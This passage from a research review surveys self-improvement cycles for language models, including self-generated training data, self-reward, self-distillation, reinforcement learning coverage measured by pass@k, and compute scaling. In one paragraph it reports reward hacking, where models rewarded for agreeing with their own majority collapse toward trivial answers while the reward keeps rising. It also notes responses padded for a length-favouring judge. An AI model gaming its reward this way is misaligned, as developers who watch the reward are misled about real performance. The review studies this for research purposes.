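*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) used longer problems in each round, whereas the experiments so far kept the questions the same. Its model, with only 14 million parameters, first learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each round, it answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than those it had trained on, then trained on its own answers and the earlier data. Although nothing checked these answers, it learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The same procedure took a model from copying strings of 10 digits to strings of more than 120.

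Harder tasks required filtering the model's answers before training on them. When the model wrote numbers in the normal order, addition failed after a few rounds because wrong answers entered the training data. Many of them were too short, so Lee and colleagues dropped any answer that was noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. The model then went from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 70-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy. For multiplication, they trained five models in parallel and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it, which raised the accuracy of the data for 5-by-6-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters, the models went from 5-digit to 9-digit factors in 31 rounds.

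In mazes, the models progressed from paths of 9 steps to paths of 30. Here Lee and colleagues could compare two kinds of check, agreement among models and a program that verified each move and the end point, and the two worked about equally well.

Adding one digit per round gives a gain ratio of 1, measured in digits, but only because the researchers chose that step. A more revealing measure is how far beyond its training data the model stays over 99% accurate. In copying and reversed addition, this margin grew roughly in a straight line as the rounds went on. Suppose the margin is s + cL after the model has extended its range by L digits, where s and c are positive constants, and each round uses the whole margin. If one round gains g = s + cL digits, the next gains

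s + c(L + g) = (1 + c)g

The gain ratio is then 1 + c, so the gains compound for as long as the pattern lasts. Lee and colleagues tried larger steps of this kind and reached 10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But they chose the steps by measuring accuracy against the true answers. A developer who didn't have those answers would have to estimate how large a step was safe.

The tasks allow this mainly because a longer problem applies the same rule more times. In reversed addition, each new digit depends on two input digits and a carry, whether it is the third digit or the ninetieth, so the model only has to keep applying the rule without error. Length also gives an exact measure of difficulty, and a program can generate any number of problems at each length. The model must also be nearly right on problems of the next length before it trains on them. Multiplication without written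 intermediate steps doesn't meet this condition, and Lee and colleagues report that self-improvement is then infeasible.

Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds. If each round lost 1% of the model's accuracy and nothing corrected the errors, accuracy would end at 43%. Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong answers to the training data and found that the model could tolerate a certain number, and more after 20 rounds than after 5. Above that number, accuracy collapsed in what they call an "error avalanche". Even in runs that succeeded, the model became less accurate over time on the problems whose wrong answers it had trained on, while still improving on longer ones.

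Lee and colleagues also tried reversed addition on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The larger one extended its range further, and both needed fewer rounds than the 14-million-parameter model. This suggests that size helps, but reversed addition is one of the simplest tasks in the study. A harder mathematics problem is rarely just a longer version of an easier one, and it may need a method the model has never used. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure difficulty in mathematics or ordinary language.

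Their result suggests a partial explanation for the low gain ratios in the table. Those experiments reused a fixed set of questions, so the gains may have shrunk partly because the models had little left to learn from those questions. A steady supply of slightly harder questions with reliable answers might have sustained the gains for longer. HSIR can't provide that supply, because it doesn't help with questions on which no attempt reaches the right answer at any point.

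## Repeated rounds in which the model supplies its own teaching signal

Reference answers, tests and stronger teachers cost money, and for many tasks they don't exist. A developer can try to replace them by having the model judge its own answers, write its own problems, or act as its own teacher with some extra help. If this worked indefinitely, the cycle could run on computing power alone. Most experiments so far have used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on narrow sets of tasks, and nearly all the experiments still relied on some input from outside the model.

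### Judging its own answers

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang and colleagues replaced the answer key with a majority vote. They had PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, answer each training question 32 times, then trained it on the solutions that reached its most common answer. People had written the questions, but the training didn't use the answers supplied with them. On GSM8K, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. The original model scored 74.4% by majority vote over many attempts, so a single attempt after training was nearly as accurate as the original model's vote.

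The gains from repeating this are limited. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Training on the most common answer pushes the right answer's share towards 100%, or towards zero if the two shares are swapped. After enough rounds, the model settles on whichever answer to each question was most common at the start. Single-attempt accuracy then stops near the original voting accuracy, unless practice on some questions changes the vote on others. Some such changes happened with PaLM, whose voting accuracy rose to 82.1%.

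For open-ended requests, where voting doesn't work, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several responses, score its own responses, and train to prefer the high-scoring ones over the low-scoring ones. The outside input was a starting set of human-written examples, some with human rankings. After training on that set, the model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test, and two rounds of self-reward raised this to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The second round's gain of 5.1 points was 0.93 times the first round's 5.4, a high ratio for these experiments. But the average response also more than doubled in length, and the test's automated judge tends to favour long responses, so some of the gain may come from padding.

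Shafayat and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. Early gains rivalled those from training on correct answers, but longer training led to reward hacking and a sudden collapse in performance. This happened because greater confidence raises the reward whether the answer is right or wrong, and no outside check corrects mistakes. A model that agrees with its own majority 70% of the time earns an average of 0.7 per attempt, while one that answers "1" to every question earns a perfect 1.0. A developer who tracked only the reward would see steady improvement even as performance collapsed.

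### Writing its own problems

Once the model's votes on a fixed set of questions stop changing, it has little more to learn from them, so the next step is to automate the supply of questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes small programming exercises, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output, and then tries to solve them. It gets a larger reward for writing exercises that it rarely solves, but none for those it never solves. A Python interpreter runs each program, so the answer key is right even when the model is wrong, just as the rules of Go determined who won each of AlphaGo Zero's games.

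In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of the model writes mathematics problems, another attempts each one several times, and a majority vote among those attempts, rather than an interpreter, supplies the answer key. The writer gets the highest reward when about half of the attempts agree with the majority. The solver can learn most from these problems, but its vote is also least reliable on them. Over three rounds, the share of correct answers in the key fell from 79% to 63%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model still gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, but the method can't work for many more rounds if that share keeps falling.

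Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, went further and gave the model only topic names, such as "abstract algebra". For each topic, the model writes a question, a worked solution and an answer. It then solves the question again from scratch and solves a paraphrase of it. A first filter keeps the question only if all three answers match. A second drops questions that the student already answers the same way on every attempt.

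The model's solution then serves as a hint for a copy of the model that acts as the teacher. The student attempts the question without the hint, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the teacher's. The student never copies the hint, and the teacher still predicts from its own knowledge, so an implausible hint has little influence. When Sick and colleagues removed the filters and made 75% of the answers wrong, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B still improved from 37.5% to 40.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A model trained to imitate the same bad data fell to 33.1%.

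With the filters on, the model's MMLU score over successive rounds was:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 37.5% | 43.1% | 47.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

The score rose by an average of 1.9 points per round for the first three rounds and 1.2 for the next four, then fell slightly. Repeat runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.8 points, so the decline could be partly noise, but thirteen more rounds clearly produced no further gain.

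These scores come from a model answering without written reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the model already scored 69.9% before self-training, which raised this only to 71.1%. Most of the large gain therefore came from learning to answer directly what the model could already work out with reasoning. On school mathematics, self-training did improve the score with reasoning, from 72.7% to 80.9%.

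The second filter also suggests why self-made problems eventually stop carrying information. Suppose the student gives the proposed answer with probability a on each of eight attempts. The question survives unless all eight agree, which has probability

1 − a^8

Nearly every question survives at a = 0.5, but only 57% survive at a = 0.9 and 8% at a = 0.99. As the model becomes more consistent, it has to write many more questions to find one worth training on. Its consistent answers can also be wrong. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the question passes the first filter but fails the second, so the mistake is never corrected. If it makes the mistake most of the time, the question passes both filters and the mistake becomes a hint. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors still enter training and that the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

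### Learning from a copy that has the answer

In the remaining experiments on self-distillation, the teacher usually has outside information, such as a reference solution. This should keep the teacher ahead of the student, however good the student becomes. But a model given the solution behaves differently from one that has to find it.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 100 mathematics problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. Without help, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens, contained about 180 words of doubt or checking, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and were right 30% of the time. When it was given the full solution, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens, contained about nine such words, and were right 98%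 of the time.

They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

A perfect verifier would have accepted every answer in both sets. The short answers still did harm. They contained no checking or backtracking, because the writer hadn't needed any, and the student learned to write as if it knew the solution. This experiment can't show whether the harm came from the lack of checking and backtracking or from the shorter length, since the two changed together.

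On-policy distillation had the same problem, even though the student wrote the answers itself. When the teacher had the full solution, the same model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%. The score fell less when the teacher had only the final write-up, without the long reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for correct answers, raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

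In chemistry, however, self-distillation shortened the answers and quickly improved the scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks are. The model can learn confident shortcuts that nearly always work on a narrow set of similar questions, but on a wide range of problems it more often starts with the wrong approach and needs the habit of noticing its mistake. A developer who tested self-distillation only on questions like those in training could easily miss this loss.

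Wu and colleagues, whose two-stage method produced students that beat their teachers, also found that a second cycle can make a model much less accurate. In the runs they used to test repetition, one complete cycle raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 18.3% to 23.2%. They then repeated the first stage on the improved model, again taught by a copy of itself that could see the solutions, and accuracy fell to 3.3%. That is about 18 correct answers out of 540 (six attempts at each of 90 problems), compared with about 125 before. When they finished the second cycle with this model as the teacher, the resulting student scored 6.1%.

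They also tried a milder option, using the 23.2% model to teach another fresh copy of the original. That student reached only 19.4%, so the better model was a worse teacher than the one before it.

Growing confidence doesn't explain this collapse, because when Wu and colleagues ran the first stage for too long, the student became less certain as its accuracy fell. Its uncertainty soon levelled off on text by the original model but kept rising on text it wrote itself. The overlap between the student's 16 most likely next tokens and the teacher's also fell, from 89% early on to 79% by the end. The student was writing text that the frozen teacher would never have written, and the teacher's predictions for how to continue it were a poor guide. Even when the second-stage teacher was given the solutions again, the student's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 12.2%.

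All of these scores come from a model with its reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning on, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 61.9%, and a separate version of the two-stage method raised this to 63.3%. The collapse happened well below the level the model could already reach by reasoning for longer.

### How fast the teacher should change

A frozen teacher matches its student less closely as the student learns, and the obvious remedy is to update the teacher too. *Spatial-OPSD* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often to do this. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answers questions about the positions and distances of objects in images. The student gets the image and the question, and the teacher also gets depth measurements, object positions and camera geometry from the datasets or from separate vision programs. Training doesn't use the correct answers.

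| When the teacher takes on the student's parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every training step | 35.1% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Never | 35.1% | 44.8% | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| After every round | 35.1% | 44.8% | 47.5% | 47.6% |

Updating the teacher at every step destroyed the model in one round. Teacher and student can drift together when this happens, because any accidental change in the student immediately becomes part of its own target. A frozen teacher avoids this but can't pass on what the student has learned. Updating the teacher between rounds gave further gains, but they shrank quickly. Successive gains were 9.6, 2.7 and 0.2 points, with each gain after the first being 0.28 and 0.06 times the previous one, respectively. The third is too small to distinguish from noise in a single run.

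Sick and colleagues found the same pattern with a teacher that changes gradually. After each training step, their teacher's parameters moved 5% of the way towards the student's. With this teacher, the MMLU score rose from 37.5% to 47.7%. The final score was 45.2% when the teacher moved only 1% of the way, and 38.1% when it copied the student at every step. Gradual averaging reduces the effect of any one bad batch of questions, but the teacher still picks up changes that persist over many batches.

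Liu and colleagues also ran three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to specialise in spatial questions. Its average score on five tests rose from 53.5% to 54.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a 5-point gain on one test, which comes from the same project as half of the training questions. Its scores on the other four tests each changed by less than a point.

### Preserving the teacher's skill

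Repeated self-teaching can also fail even if the teacher changes at a sensible pace. After each round the student becomes the next teacher, and a teacher has to make good use of the extra information, a skill the student hasn't been practising.

In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in models that play text games. In ALFWorld, the model carries out household tasks by typing commands, and in TextCraft it makes objects from ingredients. After each episode, the model writes a summary of what happened and whether it succeeded. The summary goes to a teacher copy of the model but not to a student copy. Each of the three cycles starts with new episodes, so the games keep supplying outside results.

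With an existing method called OEL, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 57.0% to 66.7% after one cycle, then fell to 61.7% and 41.4% over the next two. Across two model sizes and three sets of tasks, models trained with OEL always finished below their first-cycle scores. The models also got worse at using summaries. In a test with fixed tasks and summaries, one 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 61.5% of tasks after the first cycle and 44.8% after the third.

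Jin and colleagues made two main changes. They trained mostly on the 5% of steps where the summary altered the teacher's predictions most, since those are the steps where the student can learn something from the teacher. They also penalized the student if its predictions, when it was given the summary, no longer matched the current teacher's. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 39.6% on unfamiliar household tasks, and its results show the effect of each change separately.

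| Training | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEL alone | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| With the most informative steps only | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| With the penalty only | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| With both, and equal weight for each episode | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

The version with the best first round had the worst third round, so choosing a method by its first-round gain would have meant picking the wrong one. With both changes, the gains were 17.7, 6.2 and 3.7 points, so the ratios of each gain to the previous one were 0.35 and 0.60. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 13.8, 2.6 and then 5.0 points. Its last ratio is above 1, but this is weak evidence of compounding because there were 128 tasks and scores varied by one to four points between repeat evaluations.

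Much of the improvement may come simply from preventing the model from changing too much in one round. A penalty that preserved the student's ordinary behaviour, without summaries, did almost as well as preserving the teacher's skill with summaries, reaching 65.9% in the third cycle.

### More computation instead of more information

A teacher can also outperform its student without extra information. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In *LoOPSD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a teacher by running one block of those layers twice, which adds computation per token but leaves the parameters unchanged. They try different blocks on questions with known answers, keep the one that scores best, and train an ordinary copy of the model to match the teacher's predictions. They then search the improved model for a new block to repeat. The process ends when no repeated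 block beats the normal order on 100 separate validation questions, or after ten rounds.

This method produced one of the longest series of gains. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 128 reasoning tokens per school mathematics problem, its accuracy rose from 33.8% after the first round to 50.9% after the sixth, an average of 3.4 points per additional round. When the teacher was an ordinary copy of the model, accuracy after six rounds was 26.4%, so the repeated layers accounted for much of the difference.

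With a 400-token reasoning limit, the untrained model scored 75.0%, far above anything the six rounds achieved with 128 tokens. In those rounds, the model was learning to fit reasoning it could already do into fewer tokens. With the 400-token limit, training raised Qwen3-4B to 84.4% in the first round and 89.8% by the last, while its average response shrank from 385 tokens to 300. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 42.3% to 78.1% in one round, and later rounds added only 1.5 points. A simpler method, which only instructed the teacher to be concise, raised the same model to 76.7%.

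Results on other tasks were mixed. On logic puzzles, the first round did not improve Qwen3-1.7B, but later rounds raised its score from 42.1% to 56.2%. In a few cases, later rounds lowered scores. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, scored 95.1% after one round with a concise teacher and 93.2% after the final round.

Shorter reasoning was a benefit in these experiments, whereas Kim and colleagues found it to be a sign of damage. The most likely reason is that school mathematics problems need little exploration, and a strict token limit penalises any beyond that. The AIME problems were much harder, and the model had room to explore. A cycle meant to produce training data for difficult problems is more like the AIME case, because its developers want the long searches that lead to rare correct answers.

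### Why some runs lasted

The runs that lasted seem to differ from those that didn't mainly in how fast the student and teacher could drift, either apart or together. A slowly changing teacher prevented collapse even when the data were poor, but it didn't keep the model improving. Outside information alone doesn't explain which runs lasted. Wu and colleagues had correct reference solutions throughout, yet their model lost nearly everything in the second cycle. Sick and colleagues supplied only topic names, and their model stayed well above its starting score for 20 rounds.

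The runs that kept improving also renewed the teacher's advantage each round and tested it against something other than the model's own judgment. Fan and colleagues searched for a new teacher every round and accepted it only if it scored higher on questions with known answers. Jin and colleagues collected new episodes from games that determined whether the model had succeeded. In the spatial experiments, the teacher's advantage came from the geometry, but the questions stayed the same and no step checked whether the new teacher was better. The gains there had almost vanished by the third round. The experiments are too few, and their tasks and models too varied, to establish this pattern as a rule, but it is worth testing.

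### The remaining distance from outside supervision

On some tests, a model's self-made training signal works nearly as well as one from human-written data. Sick and colleagues compared their method with the same kind of distillation on human-written questions and solutions. Without written reasoning, training on self-made questions produced 88% of the supervised gain for Gemma 4 E2B and about three-quarters of it for the larger E4B. With reasoning, the self-trained models scored slightly higher than the supervised ones, at 63.0% against 62.8% for E2B and 76.0% against 75.3% for E4B. R-Zero, which also generates its own questions, reached 61.6% and 72.9% when they reran it.

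In the spatial experiments, the gap between self-teaching and supervised training was larger on the test most like the training data. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 44.8% after one round of self-teaching, 49.1% with reinforcement learning on correct answers, and 51.4% with direct training on those answers. For Gemma-3-4B, the gap between self-teaching and direct training was almost 17 points. But on three of the other four tests, the self-taught Qwen model did better than both supervised versions, perhaps because training on the answers had made them more specialised.

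Even methods that learn without labels use them to decide when to stop. Sick and colleagues scored their model on MMLU to find that seven rounds were better than twelve, and they leave a stopping rule that needs no labels to future work. Such methods may not need many labels. Fan and colleagues got almost the same result with 200 labelled questions as with 1,100 (78.0% against 78.6%). But those were school mathematics problems, whose answer keys are easy to write. Even 200 reliable answers could be hard to get for work beyond what people can do.

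## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

A model gains little from further rounds of filtering and retraining once it solves each training problem either every time or never. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, although it also learns from failed attempts and developers spend far more on it. If it only makes a model more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally, the base model limits what repeated cycles can achieve, and the gains must stop until there is a better one. If it can add abilities, each round could let the model solve new problems.

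### The sharpening account

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one success, and training makes similar answers more likely. Enough repetition can bring the success rate close to 100%. If the model never solves the problem, all 16 attempts score zero, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing.

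Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, gave the name "sharpening" to training that concentrates a model on its own best answers. Their mathematics covers a model that judges itself, for example by how probable it finds a whole answer, with no outside verifier. If π(y*) is the probability that the base model produces its top-rated answer y* to a question, the number of samples that training needs grows at least in proportion to

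C = average over questions of 1/π(y*)

When that probability is 5% for every question, C is 20. When it is 5% for half of the questions and 0.01% for the other half, C is 5,010, and the rarest answers account for nearly all of it. This is a worst-case result for methods that only sample from the base model and read its probabilities. Huang and colleagues also prove that deliberately exploring unusual answers can sometimes do better.

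An outside verifier changes what counts as a good answer, but it can reward a good answer only after the model produces one. Practice on problems the model sometimes solves may still raise its chances on a problem it has never solved, and the dispute is mostly about how often that happens. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice an answer is out of reach when it is too unlikely to appear in the number of attempts a developer can run.

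### Comparing models with their base models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the sharpening account by giving models many attempts at the same problems before and after reinforcement learning. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve however often it tries. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in trained versions that other groups had released. The tasks were mathematics, programming and questions about images, and the maximum number of attempts per problem ranged from 128 to 1,024.

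The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models typically caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved.

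By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored well above its base model, however many attempts each was given. This suggests that a stronger teacher can supply methods the student lacked, whereas reinforcement learning has to start from what the model already produces.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on a set of competition problems, which is a cleaner comparison because they controlled the data. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on the 2,000 problems it trained on and on 821 others from the same collection:

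| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss of coverage here is smaller than the paper's headline claim suggests. After 150 steps, the loss is within chance variation, and three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished slightly above the base model on new problems. The drop of about 5 points by step 450 is harder to attribute to chance. Over the last 300 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so the model was increasingly learning the particular problems it was trained on.

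If 150 steps count as a round, the model gained 14.9, 2.0 and then 1.2 points on new problems. The gains shrank while the model was still about 40 points below what its base model could reach in 256 attempts, so the limit of the base model's abilities can't have slowed this run. Something else stopped the training from using abilities the base model already had, much as AlphaGo Zero's network stopped learning from a search that was still far stronger than the network.

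Yue and colleagues suggest that language models are more confined by their starting point than AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, because the space of possible texts is too large to explore from scratch. Pretraining makes the search manageable by steering the model towards sensible text. But anything far from that text is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps the model close to where it began.

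### What pass@k can measure

With a thousand attempts, a model may get the right final answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, and Yue and colleagues read the solutions to check whether the reasoning was sound. On the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' lead, though these samples are small.

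*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and others in which judging the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, changed the comparison between base and trained models. Judging the reasoning has limits too, since *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers guaranteed neither that a model's answer depended on its written reasoning nor that a reader could check it. It tested the first by measuring how much the answer changed when the reasoning was cut short, and the second by measuring whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

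A more basic objection is that a solution which appears once in 1,000 attempts is hardly an ability, because nobody can use it without a verifier to pick it out. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 50% is an enormous improvement for a user, whether or not the ability counts as new. Rare solutions are still valuable for the cycle, because developers have a verifier and train the next round on the solutions it accepts. Pass@k at large k is therefore a fairly good measure of the training data a model can supply for the next round, though a poor measure of how useful the model is.

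### Longer training and harder tasks

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats a common complaint that the early studies stopped training after a few hundred steps, before the model had time to find anything new. *ProRL* (2025) trained for longer. Khatri and colleagues describe a run of about 2,000 steps and 16,000 processor-hours, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks. *ProRL* reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, and scores that rivalled those of larger models on some tests. Coverage grew most clearly on tasks where the base model started out weak.

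Longer training alone isn't enough to keep a model improving. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, one run's programming scores fell sharply when it continued with the same settings, and other runs levelled off. Such training usually penalises the model for straying too far from a reference copy of itself. Replacing the reference copy and resetting the optimiser, the part of the program that tracks recent parameter changes, allowed further progress. This resembles the self-distillation experiments in which updating the teacher between rounds worked better than keeping it frozen.

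ProRL and Yue's experiments differed in training length, but also in other ways. Yue and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and their model's coverage fell during training. ProRL used many kinds of task, a smaller model and several techniques to keep training stable. The two results are compatible if coverage grows mainly on tasks that were poorly represented in pretraining, but neither study isolates that cause.

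The October 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues comes closer, because the same trained models improve on some tasks and get worse on others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, and measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts. On most mathematics tests, single-attempt accuracy rose and pass@1024 fell, as in Yue's results. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle outside the training data, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, though its single-attempt accuracy fell.

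Small changes in the data could reverse the result. Cheng and colleagues reversed the change in Qwen's coverage on a programming test by adding 5,000 programming problems to its training set. When the two models were trained on identical mathematics problems, their coverage on AIME 2025 changed in opposite directions, as did their results on many tests in other subjects.

### Choosing a method and inventing one

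A higher pass@1024 might not mean that the model has learned something new. Cheng and colleagues separate choosing a method from carrying it out, and prove that changing only how often a model picks each method can either raise or lower coverage.

Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of attempts and method B in 10%. On a test where A solves nine-tenths of the problems and B solves only the other tenth, the model scores 82% with one attempt per problem and close to 100% with 64. If training makes it always use A, its one-attempt score rises to 90% and its 64-attempt score falls to 90%. Now suppose only one method works, and the model tries it once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, is about 10%. If training makes the method a hundred times more common, pass@1024 rises to nearly 100%, even though the model could already use the method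 before training.

Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort the solutions by method. On 240 questions with 16 attempts each, Qwen used an average of 3.24 methods per question before training and 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that none of the base model's 16 attempts had used. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions in every attempt, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

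These methods may have been rare in the base model rather than absent. A method that a model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Telling the difference would take hundreds or thousands of attempts per question, and even then a larger sample could include a method that had seemed to be missing.

Combining things that the model already does is a more promising source of new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves the separate steps of a task, which enables complex chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time, independently. It will solve the whole problem about once in 3,100 attempts, far beyond any ordinary number of attempts. If it practises the steps on easier problems until it gets each right 90% of the time, it will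 solve the whole problem 59% of the time.

The model needs those easier problems because the hard ones give it no reward at first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same lack of reward and argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past its base model's limits. Lee's addition experiments used a similar sequence, with problems one digit longer in each round.

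The strict claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities therefore seems too strong. It fits short training runs on mathematics well, but pretraining covers mathematics heavily, and most of the early experiments were done there. On problems that the base model seldom solves but has the component skills for, reinforcement learning can extend what the model solves with a realistic amount of computation. The limit on gains from repeated cycles therefore depends on the supply of suitable problems as well as on the base model. However, most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and they don't show how far reinforcement learning can extend the abilities of the best commercial models.

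### How performance rises with computation

Whichever account is right, the gains have to be worth their cost. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the average success rate on problems held out from training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

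For example, if R₀ = 30%, A = 60% and B = 1, the model reaches 45% at C_mid, and successive doublings of computation add 5.0, 4.0, 2.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The ratio of each gain to the one before falls from 0.8 towards 0.5. If each round instead uses the same amount of computation as the last, the gains after C_mid are 5.0, 2.5 and 1.5 points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on an eight-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Their recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61% in their comparison with other methods. The ceiling depended on training choices as well as the base model. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one version of the recipe, and allowing longer answers also raised it. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower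 ceilings.

Results were much better with a stronger base model, Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token and has many more in total. Its performance ceiling was much higher than the eight-billion-parameter model's, and it passed that model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. This fits the view that a cycle needs better base models to keep going. It doesn't show whether training added abilities, because Khatri and colleagues measured average success, which also rises when a model only becomes more reliable.

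It is also hard to predict when gains will level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to their first 200 training steps, plotted against the logarithm of computation, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

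Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's April 2026 report on a larger commercial model, Muse Spark, whose training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps and did not plateau over the range Meta reported. But on such a curve, each equal gain requires multiplying the number of training steps by the same factor. Scores on training tasks can also keep rising after progress on new problems has slowed, as they did in Yue's run.

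### How much a model learns per attempt

Ord thinks that reinforcement learning is expensive because it gives the model so little to learn from. In pretraining, every token tells the model how good its prediction was. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail verifier, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single result. In information theory, a result that succeeds with probability p carries on average

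H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.29 when p is 0.05, and 0.01 when p is 0.001. A 10,000-token attempt therefore yields at most one bit, and much less on the hardest problems. In an October 2025 essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that the change from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. As tasks get longer, the model has to do more work for each result.

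*How well does RL scale* estimates that an improvement the size of one GPT generation would take roughly 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning computation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining computation. Ord, citing Jones and Epoch AI, treats that as equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference computation. He also estimates that reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain, which turns 1,000 into 1,000,000. The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Jones found that in the game Hex, 100 times more training replaces about 225 times more search, and using that figure lowers the estimate to about 50,000.

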